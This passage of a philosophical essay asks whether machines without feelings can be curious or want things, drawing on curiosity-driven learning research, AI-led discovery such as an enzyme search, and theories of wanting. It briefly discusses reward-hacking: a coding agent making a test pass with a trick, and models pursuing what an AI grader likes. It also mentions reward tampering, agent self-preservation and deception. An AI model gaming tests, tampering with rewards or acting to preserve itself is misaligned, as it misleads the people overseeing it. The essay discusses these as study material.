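4. The program receives the reward $r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\rVert^2$, where $\hat{\phi}$ is the prediction, $\phi$ is what actually happened and $\eta$ sets the size of the reward.
5. The second network learns from its mistake, so the same event will usually earn less next time.

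Suppose there are only two features and $\eta$ is 1. If the program predicts (0.2, 0.9) and gets (0.6, 0.6), its reward is (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125. If it predicts (0.5, 0.6) the next time and gets the same result, its reward is only 0.005, so it will do better somewhere else. Carruthers's rat loses interest in a familiar maze in much the same way.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The programs did not learn from the score, but one version still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., a program discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curiosity-driven programs controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies eventually grew long enough to break the game software.

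The programs also learned to avoid dying, although nobody penalised them for dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. If it had sent them somewhere new, the same reward would have encouraged them to die. In some games, such as Ice Hockey, a curious program could do worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues suspect that the method worked so often because designers build games so that players who look for new things also make progress.

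These results are old and come from simple games, but the programs stayed active for long periods with no outside task. The researchers had given them their motive, and a defender of the passivity argument could object on that ground. But evolution gave raccoons their motive too, and few people would call a raccoon passive for that reason.

Rewarding a program for surprise goes wrong when something can never become predictable. The program could watch television static forever and keep collecting rewards, because watching would never help it predict the next picture. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991.

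Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid this problem through their choice of features. They trained the first network only to work out which action the program had taken between one screen and the next. This training doesn't require the network to keep track of leaves blowing in the wind, because they don't depend on what the program does. But Burda and colleagues then put a television in a maze and gave the program an action that changed the channel, so the pictures did depend on what the program did. The television slowed learning drastically, though in long runs some programs still learned to reach the goal.

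Another fix is to reward the program for *learning progress*, meaning improvement in its predictions. Schmidhuber had this idea in 1991 too, but in 2017 Pathak's group still thought nobody had a practical way to measure progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures it with two networks. One predicts what the program will see next. The other estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is that estimate minus the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Static is just as hard to predict after training as before, so the program gets almost no reward for watching it. A new room gives a reward only while the program is learning its layout.

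Hou and colleagues compared several methods on a task in which a simulated car explores a valley. In one version, they added an action that replaced the car's true position and speed with random numbers. Without this action, Pathak's method reached about 91% of the possible states and the new learning-progress method about 77%. With it, Pathak's method reached only 13%, while the learning-progress method still reached 67%.

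### Curiosity bonuses in language models

Language models can have too little variety in what they try. Developers often train them to reason by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics or programming problems, and the models then tend to settle early on a few ways of solving them. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus to this kind of training. Part of it depends on how unlikely the model found the words of its own answer:

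$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of word fragments in the answer, and $\pi(o_t)$ is the probability the model gave each fragment, given the question and the fragments before it. An answer made of unlikely fragments gets a bigger bonus. A second kind of bonus is based on several estimates of how well the answer will do, and grows when they disagree.

The first bonus rewards correct answers more when they are unusual for the model, and penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The method improved results by about three points on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students.

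Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward, because otherwise the model might learn to write strange, poor answers that earn the bonus. This is a version of the noisy TV problem in which the model produces the noise itself.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) also reports that rewarding variety helps, because it can bring out behaviour that ordinary sampling would be unlikely to find. It was still an open question how to do this safely when no program can check the answers. Some developers use rewards the model calculates for itself, but these don't always encourage exploring. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026), for example, describes methods that reward a model for being certain or giving answers that vary less in meaning.

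In a paper's title, "curiosity" can also mean something closer to the value of information. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) describes a program that operates apps on a phone. When it is uncertain how to use an app, it looks for information and makes itself a reference card. It does this to complete a task for its user, so it is more like the detective than the woman who lay awake over a quiz question.

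*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes a 2025 experiment in which a language model could set its own tasks. It proposed and solved tasks, but it tended to repeat itself and depended a lot on how the researchers worded its instructions. The researchers had used an existing model and had not trained it to explore. That missing training could explain the repetition just as well as a missing emotion, though a defender of the passivity argument might say the model repeated itself because nothing interested it.

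### An agent that wants only knowledge

The French computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed an agent whose only goal is to gain information. He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which considers every world that a computer could simulate, gives simpler worlds more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run AIXI exactly, because the calculation would never end. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau objects that AIXI still needs a "teacher" to define its rewards. His own agent doesn't need one, because it aims only to explore its world as well as possible.

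Orseau explains in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that exploring and exploiting are the same for this agent, so it never has to choose between them. With the gambler's two levers, it could expect to gain about 0.88 *bits* of information from its first pull of the unknown one and nothing from any later pull. A bit is the amount someone learns from a fair coin toss. Even with a single pull left, the agent would choose the unknown lever. Afterwards, it would have no preference between a lever that paid 100 and one that paid 20.

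He also points out that knowledge is harder to fake than reward. Ring and Orseau studied imaginary agents that could alter their own inputs. A reward-seeking agent may set its reward signal to the maximum and leave it there. A knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing from data it had made up, because it would already know what they contained.

The 2011 agent worked properly only in worlds without chance. Orseau admits that in other worlds it might watch a detuned television forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this older kind of agent entropy-seeking and distinguishes it from information-seeking agents. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that someone could stop an entropy-seeking agent from exploring by giving it a rich enough source of noise.

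Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the design by having the agent seek the largest expected change in its beliefs. If $w(\nu)$ is the probability it gives to a possible world $\nu$ before an observation, and $w'(\nu)$ the probability afterwards, the change is

$$\sum_\nu w'(\nu)\log\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}$$

The agent can't predict the static on a television, but all the worlds it considers may predict the same kind of static. If they do, seeing the static doesn't change the probability of any of those worlds, so the sum is zero. The repaired agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and it avoids traps it could never escape.

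If curiosity is a state that moves its subject to find something out for its own sake, then curiosity is the only motive Orseau's agent has, and the agent's definition doesn't include any feeling. The agent would also have a reason to protect itself, since it couldn't learn anything after being destroyed. But because the agent is a mathematical construction, it shows only that the idea of unfeeling curiosity is consistent, and not that someone could build a machine that worked this way.

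### Exploring until something goes wrong

Some agents explore more than is good for them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that keep acting for ever and can't rule out any computable world in advance. It calls an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable world, the gap between the reward it can expect and the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero with probability 1. This standard is fairly lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can still meet it by doing as well as possible from inside the pit.

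The theorem also needs the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's prospects never approach the maximum reward for ever. Under this assumption, any event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that after some point it never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring about its destruction. Cohen and colleagues think the word is fair because almost anything capable in the real world could destroy itself.

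The proof is easier to follow with a red button that the agent keeps coming across:

1. Suppose the agent presses the button a few times and then never again.
2. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more press would bring the maximum reward for ever.
3. In that world the agent would keep missing the best possible outcome, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal.
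4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep pressing the button. The same goes for every other course of action that a computer could specify, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.
5. If one of these has at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, that is about 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

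A slightly weaker theorem covers agents that reach the best performance only on average over time. The results apply to agents such as Inq, which *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes as getting distracted from reward by its inquisitiveness, because the more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to go.

One of the three researchers who proved the theorem wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

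Sensible agents don't have to meet that standard. AIXI, for example, doesn't, and it may at some point stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 every time after that, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The agent counts reward at each future step 10% less than at the step before.

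At the start there is a 25% chance that the second action already works. Trying it once is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for always playing safe. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever work is only 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent gives up. It might therefore miss a large reward, but it might also never press the red button again.

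Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent called Mentee, which leaves exploring to a mentor, perhaps a human. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control and watch the mentor. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The danger of exploring then depends on the mentor, who should be an expert in the task, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. Mentee waits for someone else before trying anything new, much as Marsh would expect of an unfeeling machine, but it does so because its designers worried about what it would try on its own.

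## Whether scientific discovery needs curiosity

A defender of the passivity argument could accept that programs explore mazes and video games and still expect a machine without feelings to discover nothing important in science, since scientists so often say that curiosity drives their work. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems and finding new molecules, so this expectation could be checked against their results.

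Curiosity is thought to help scientists in at least four ways: choosing a problem, noticing when something is odd, continuing when nothing works, and telling which results matter. A system without curiosity might be able to do some of these things but not others.

Morton imagines a young scientist with superb training, patience and intelligence who has no curiosity about her subject. She wants a career and will push a theory if it helps her get one. Morton expects her to do excellent work, make significant discoveries and perhaps become eminent. But he thinks she is unlikely to take her field in a radically new direction, find a deep flaw in its methods, or risk a lifetime of obscurity for something that seemed important to her. He compares her to a child prodigy with a marvellous technique who doesn't love music.

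Morton also considers the objection that good research needs certain habits but not the emotions that go with them. A chemist can check her results carefully without feeling anything about them. He answers that people would find it hard to keep up some of these habits if nothing worried or fascinated them. But he claims this only about "creatures at all like us", which leaves open whether a machine could keep up the habits without such emotions.

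### Choosing a problem

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that science depends on intellectual passions. Scientists could establish endless facts, but nearly all of them would be trivial, and no formula picks out the few worth having. Polanyi thought that scientists have to feel which questions are promising. In *The Passionate Scientist* (2002), the philosopher Paul Thagard reports finding more than two hundred emotion words in *The Double Helix*, James Watson's short memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure. He argues that interest, wonder and hope draw scientists toward some questions and away from others.

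Watson's memoir records what he remembered feeling, but it doesn't quite show that he chose his problem because of those feelings. He also badly wanted to beat the chemist Linus Pauling to the answer, and Morton's careerist could have wanted that too.

AI systems have so far provided little evidence about choosing which problems to solve, because people have nearly always chosen for them. For example, OpenAI solved a mathematics puzzle that people had picked out long before. A prominent mathematician pointed out that he had already spent a good while working on it with OpenAI's models, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, but physicists have usually already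 decided that a problem is worth solving when they call it open.

The same is true of some laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which people chose 15 targets and two Claude models designed *binders* for them, proteins that latch tightly onto a target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the models worked from a long prompt, and two outside firms made and tested the designs. Some of the best held their targets several times more tightly than the best published result.

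Models can choose what to work on if given a broad enough aim. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take its owner no more than 20 minutes a month. The model screened 22 ideas and picked a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. Morton's careerist chooses research topics in much the same way, by asking which are likely to advance her career.

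To test whether a model would choose a scientific problem well without such an aim, someone would have to give it money and time without telling it what to work on. The 2025 experiment in which a language model set its own tasks came fairly close. That model tended to repeat itself, but it was much weaker than the models of late 2026.

### Noticing an anomaly

Morton gives a good example of how curiosity helps people notice things. A chemist testing babies' bottles finds that an enzyme isn't breaking down a protein it should break down. This seems irrelevant to the safety of the bottles, so she shouldn't drop her work to pursue it, but she stays alert for anything that might explain it. Morton argues that she can't do this in one sitting, because she doesn't know when a clue will turn up. Her curiosity has to persist while she does other work and affect what she notices.

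Anthropic's search for new enzymes tested something similar. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that many important discoveries in biology began when a scientist noticed something odd. CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, first came to their attention as a strange repeating sequence in bacterial DNA. Claude found a similar pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The account by Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, and the one in SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* give these steps:

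1. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to find new systems built around *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. It was to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins, using unknown genes next to the enzyme's gene as a clue.
2. Copies of the model Claude Mythos 5 worked as agents for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions, without human input. One agent planned and ran each task and a second reviewed it. They also opened new tasks as they went.
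3. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes and scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes.
4. A supervising agent sent another one to check the DNA just in front of the genes for an unusual group of these enzymes. That agent read the DNA as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T. It wrote that the stretch was "spectacular" and that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".
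5. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the pattern with known systems and searched the literature. It then filed a report, one of 19 that the agents left for people to read.

Anthropic calls the system ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It has an enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. The gaps between the repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. In data from one virus, short RNAs copied from the row made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they have a function. Nobody yet knows what that function is, and Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active.

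According to SMARTmania, the instructions didn't mention repeats. If that is right, the agent noticed something it hadn't been specifically told to look for and did extra work to understand it. The word "spectacular" is poor evidence that it felt excited, since a model trained on scientists' writing will tend to use their words. Its behaviour is more informative, because it paid more attention to the odd stretch and kept investigating until it could say what was odd about it, as a system with a functional form of curiosity would.

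The agent's instructions could also explain its behavior without curiosity. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the request was for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. An agent with that instruction has a reason to follow up anything strange, just as the detective has a reason to follow up a strange alibi.

### How far people guided the search

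Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the discovery wasn't new. The Irish Times reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022. He and his colleagues nicknamed them "jumbotrons", after the unusually large viruses that carry them. They hadn't published their findings, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper with Claude while using it for his work.

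Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. It also distinguished the enzyme from the larger system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein. Mestre says his group had recognised the repeats more than a year before. The group had used data from a 2022 experiment, and Anthropic says its agents later retrieved the same data on their own.

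Mestre told CNN he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that people had put more knowledge and direction into the search than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also emphasised the expertise behind the search. Four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the lead author once worked for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, saying Claude started with only a general aim and had to decide for itself which parts of the data deserved attention.

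Who found the repeats first matters for credit, but the agent could have noticed them for itself even if someone else found them earlier. It matters more whether the agent already had a hint from its training or instructions. The Irish Times reports that the scientists supplied five example enzymes but did not describe their exact prompts, so outsiders can't rule out such a hint.

Even if people gave the agent no hint, they chose the family of enzymes, the database and the clue about neighbouring genes. But Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, describes the instruction as high-level, and no published account describes anyone telling the agent where to find a row of repeats. Most likely, people chose the problem and framed the search, while an agent spotted the pattern and saw that it might be important.

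### Persisting without reward

Polanyi thought that obsession with a problem was the source of all inventive power. He liked how the physiologist Ivan Pavlov advised his pupils to get up with their problem in the morning, take it to breakfast and dream about it at night. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica is a good example from the history of CRISPR, because he kept working on a problem that Morton's careerist would probably have dropped. He came across the repeats as a doctoral student in the early 1990s. He needed about ten years to find that some of the DNA between them matched viral DNA, and then several journals rejected his paper.

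AI agents are very good at persisting through tedious work. Finkelstein said they can quickly pursue a very large number of unproductive paths, including searches that would leave students too tired or bored to find anything. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an engineering task that took much longer than the enzyme search. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 other agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The resulting system runs on a laptop.

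In people, one emotion often makes up for the effects of another. Passion, for example, helps scientists keep working through boredom, tiredness and discouragement. A system that suffers from none of these may need less passion to do the same amount of work.

But Mojica also had to decide, for years and with little to show for it, whether the repeats were still worth his time. The agents that wrote the operating system had an instruction to finish it and could test whether their code worked, so their eight days of work are weak evidence about how an agent would handle ten years of research like his. An agent that never gives up might also spend those ten years on a hopeless problem, so a good researcher needs some way to tell when to stop.

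### Judging which result matters

Polanyi illustrated this job with the work of Theodore Richards, an American chemist who won a Nobel Prize for measuring atomic weights with great precision. Chemists later learned that most elements are mixtures of atoms with different weights, which made Richards's figures much less interesting, though they were as accurate as ever. Frederick Soddy, another chemist, compared them to the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

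The example shows that accuracy doesn't make a result important. It gives less support to the idea that scientists recognize important results through passion. Chemists had been passionate about atomic weights, and they changed their minds because they learned something about atoms. Thagard also points out that scientists find some theories elegant and others ugly, and he thinks these reactions help them decide which to accept. But HOTCO, his computer model of such decisions, represents an emotional reaction as a positive or negative value attached to an idea, and the program can run whether or not it feels anything.

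In the enzyme search, the agents did most of the first sorting, cutting thousands of candidates down to 19 reports. People then studied ART in the laboratory. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing". The agent also had an advantage over Mojica, because by 2026 biologists knew that a row of repeats could lead to a Nobel Prize. Noticing a resemblance to a famous discovery is much easier than seeing the importance of something unfamiliar. ART may still turn out not to matter much. Sudre said that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

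Scripps News also quotes Finkelstein as saying that AI excels at looking for a needle in a haystack, not at the "imaginative breakthrough". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a different weakness in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. Judging what a user wants isn't quite the same as judging which result matters, but both require a sense of what other people will find important. According to One Useful Thing, even Fable 5.2 still falls well behind humans in parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

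### Why the models fall short

Morton might blame some of this on a lack of emotion. He thinks inquiry without emotion would tend to be shallower, and that curiosity's most important feature is that it is hard to satisfy. A curious person who already has an adequate answer may lie awake thinking of far-fetched ways to check it. If nothing bothers a model about its first attempt, it has less reason to make a second. But plenty of passionate people also misjudge what others want from them, so Astra's trouble with its users may have another explanation.

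Training on set tasks that a program or another model can grade could produce the same weaknesses. A model can do well at these tasks by quickly producing an acceptable answer, and it may get little practice at discarding a decent idea or deciding which of ten true findings matters most. thezvi also complains that Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, as one would expect from such training.

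Limited memory may matter too. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that these two slightly older models can each take in about a million *tokens*, or fragments of text, at once. The enzyme search used 215.6 million, so a model with that limit could have held less than half a percent of the search at once. A biologist who has spent two years in the same laboratory knows what her colleagues have already read and what would surprise them. A model without that background, like a capable temp on the first day, will struggle to say which finding is important. Memory is a weaker explanation when a model misreads a short request, because the model can take in the whole request at once.

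Researchers could partly separate these explanations. They could give a model full records of an organisation's past projects and see whether it got better at picking out key findings. They could also reward models in training for revising their work, and see whether the habit carried over to new kinds of research. If neither helped, missing emotion would look like a more likely explanation. If the training did help, it might have worked by giving the model something like dissatisfaction, a state that kept it checking until the answer was good enough. That would be a functional emotion, and the experiment wouldn't show whether the model felt it.

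A machine might also replace the worry that keeps Morton's chemist alert by listing every unexplained result and comparing each new finding with the list. This would be tiresome for a person, but a program could do it thousands of times a day.

AI systems have noticed an unexpected pattern and worked through huge, dull searches without showing any curiosity beyond what their instructions called for. They can also sort results, though in the enzyme search people still reviewed the reports and ran the experiments. Nobody has properly tested whether they would choose a worthwhile problem without instructions, stay with it for years while others doubted it, or recognise the importance of something quite unlike earlier discoveries. Morton's careerist probably wouldn't do these things either, and most working scientists rarely do. A machine without curiosity might therefore miss some of the most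 original discoveries, but machines have done research without it once someone has given them a goal.

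## When a machine can be said to want something

The agents in the enzyme search worked because people had given them a goal. It is natural to say they wanted to find new enzymes, but whether they literally did depends on what counts as evidence of wanting. People who attribute wants to machines, or refuse to, mostly use one of four standards. They look at whether talk of wanting predicts what the machine does, at how it chooses, at whether anything is at stake for it, or at whether the want belongs only to a character it plays.

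Two machines will serve as examples: AlphaZero playing chess, and a coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs. A programmer has asked the agent to make some code pass a test, a small program that checks whether the code works.

### Predicting what a machine will do

Suppose a woman playing against AlphaZero leaves her queen undefended. If she assumes that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, she will expect to lose her queen, which she couldn't predict from the voltages in its chips. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting behavior from assumed beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*, and used a chess computer as one of his examples. He thought that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behavior this way, and that nothing more is required.

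Philosophers call views of this kind *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require them to be conscious or intelligent. This may make it too generous, because even a thermostat could then count as wanting the room at 20 degrees, though anyone who knows how the switch works can predict it just as well without mentioning wants. For AlphaZero, however, the only practical way to predict what it will do is to attribute wants to it.

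Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* that purely behaviour-based approaches inherently require coherence. AlphaZero easily meets this requirement because all its moves serve the same end. The coding agent is less consistent. It may repair the code one time and write a trick that only makes the test pass the next. Someone who had watched it do both might predict its behaviour better by supposing that it wants the test to pass and doesn't much care whether the code works.

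### How the machine chooses

Two programs can behave alike for different reasons. An impossibly large table listing a move for every position could play exactly as AlphaZero does without comparing anything. The philosopher Patrick Butlin therefore looks at how a system learns and chooses. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, he argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that programs trained on labelled examples are not. A program that labels photographs learns the right answer for each one, and its answer doesn't affect which photograph comes next. AlphaZero's moves change the positions it will face later, and it learns to use this effect.

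Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that those of these systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. For example, AlphaZero can work out what would follow from giving up a bishop, then give it up because it rates the resulting position highly.

AlphaZero's status after training was a problem for the theory that ties desire to learning. Butlin's slides for a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, suggest a solution. He proposes that for a state to be a good or bad experience, it must, apart from being conscious, pick out something present or imagined and move the system to pursue or avoid it, probably by influencing further thinking. AlphaGo had a network that scored imagined positions, and the scores made AlphaGo more or less likely to play toward them. This happened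 during ordinary play, without reward or learning, so Butlin sees no reason to think that such states need continued training.

A coding agent may keep a written plan, such as "make the login test pass". If someone changed the plan to "remove the login page", the agent would act quite differently. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses agents like this, which store sentences about what they have observed and what they want. On Jerry Fodor's theory, to want something is to have a sentence in the mind that plays the right role, and these agents have such sentences in plain English. The paper concludes that many theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both, but acknowledges that someone who thinks desires require humanlike inner workings could disagree.

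There is also some evidence of preferences inside the models. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes an experiment in which Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that tracked how much a model preferred each task. When they strengthened the pattern, the model chose tasks it would otherwise have turned down. But removing the pattern left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it was at most part of the mechanism behind those choices. Strengthening it also had no effect in a larger model.

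### Having something at stake

Someone could accept all this and still say that AlphaZero wants nothing, because losing does it no harm. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Damasio, who studied Elliot, think that feelings arise from the need to survive. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they argue that a robot has no use for feelings as long as people keep its wires connected and its temperature comfortable. By this standard, the coding agent wants nothing either, since it is no worse off if it fails.

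Butlin questions whether a machine needs interests of its own. Animals have good and bad experiences connected with reproduction, which doesn't keep the individual alive. A machine could copy the processes behind those experiences, and he thinks conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system. A defender of the stake standard could answer that animals have those processes only because their ancestors had to survive and reproduce. But explaining where the wants came from doesn't show that a copy of them wouldn't be wants too.

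*Desire homuncularism* takes a position between these two. It suggests that a mind may need the kind of caring that living things have, which builds up from many small parts that each maintain something. But it defines this requirement by what the parts do, so a machine could in principle meet it.

### Playing a character

Unlike a chess program, a language model may be playing a character that wants things. An actor playing a wounded soldier keeps track of the soldier's pain without being in pain. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argued with colleagues in 2023 that a language model does something similar when it talks as if it wanted or feared something. On this view, the coding agent's wish to help belongs to the helpful assistant the model portrays.

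Williams distinguishes two ways a model might play a character. It may do so for a while because a user invites it to, for example by proposing a game of pirates. Or it may be playing a character all the time, with the assistant as one of many it has learned to represent. If so, its apparent wants should change when it changes character, and Gilg's group found that its preferences do.

Some philosophers reply that the model brings the assistant into existence rather than playing it, so the assistant's wants are real and belong to the assistant. Williams leans toward the role-play view, because the model's behaviour seems to depend on a fairly compact internal representation of which character it is being, much as an actor keeps a part in mind, whereas a human personality isn't stored in one place. But the difference may not matter much to anyone the model harms. Shanahan and his colleagues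 warned that a model playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much damage as a person under serious threat.

The four standards give the following verdicts:

| Standard | AlphaZero | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Wants to win | Wants the test to pass, as far as its choices are consistent |
| How it chooses | Wants to win, in a thin sense, because it compares imagined results | Probably has wants, but the evidence about its inner workings is partial |
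| Something at stake | Wants nothing | Wants nothing |
| Role-play | Does not apply, because it plays no character | The assistant character wants to help, and the model may want nothing |

If wanting is judged by prediction or inner structure, a machine can want something whether or not it feels anything. A defender of the passivity argument therefore has to rely on stakes or role-play. Role-play helps little, because a machine that constantly plays a character with wants would still act on them.

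### Two senses of "goal"

The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry looks at whether a system has anything at stake. His 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?* responds to three scientists who had warned about AI systems that evolve. He thinks the fear of machines seeking power rests on using the word "goal" for two very different things. In his view, evolved creatures have "non-negotiable, context-invariant drives", tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive, while software has narrow targets that depend on context and no self to preserve.

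Boudry applies the same distinction to deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception still serves an interest, because moths that fool predators leave more copies of their genes. When a language model misleads a user, its future spread does not depend on whether the user believes it. Boudry concludes that the model produces only the appearance of deception, though he admits that the appearance can be worrying enough.

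Boudry also quotes a reply to this way of thinking from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group was answering Séb Krier of Google, who objects to the assumption that capable AI must be a single entity with its own drives. It points out that developers inside the leading AI companies routinely talk about their models' motivations because it is "useful and predictive". Boudry responds that this assumes drives are the only way to make sense of what the models do. He adds that the group misread Krier, who was asking whether the goals of any one system are coherent enough to treat it as a single agent.

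If prediction is the right standard, the group's reply is enough. An engineer who expects the coding agent to cheat when an honest solution is too slow can guard against it without knowing whether the agent has anything like genes at stake. Boudry could agree with her about what the agent will do and still deny that it wants anything, but they would then disagree mostly about the word "want".

Krier's question about coherence is about more than words, because a machine with one lasting goal would behave differently from one that takes up a new target with every request. The agents that spent eight days writing an operating system kept to one target for longer than Boudry's description suggests, but they had the same instruction throughout.

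Boudry's account of evolved goals also leaves out a lot of what people want. Someone may want to finish a crossword on the train and forget about it at the station. That is still a want, even though it is narrow, depends on context and has nothing to do with survival. Boudry also writes that AI systems want only what people have programmed into them, but nobody writes a language model's preferences into it line by line. The model acquires them in training, and developers have to run experiments to find out what they are.

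### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to know why language models seem enthusiastic about some tasks and frustrated by others, and suspected that the reason was how models learn. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model learning to predict human writing will do better if it keeps track of emotions. It may then use the same machinery when it plays the assistant.

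The researchers looked for this machinery as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions and similar states, from "afraid" to "worthless".
2. Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, about 205,000 in all. In each story a character felt the emotion, but Claude was not allowed to use the word or a direct synonym.
3. The researchers fed the stories back into Claude and recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers. They averaged the numbers over each story, skipping the first 49 word fragments, where the emotion might not be clear yet.
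4. For each emotion, they took the average over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
5. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral conversations. What remained was the *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity typical of that emotion.

The list includes "bored" and "puzzled" but not "curious", so the study has no vector for curiosity itself.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, and the researchers changed only the number of milligrams. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector weaker. The main difference among the vectors also matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, with a correlation of 0.81.

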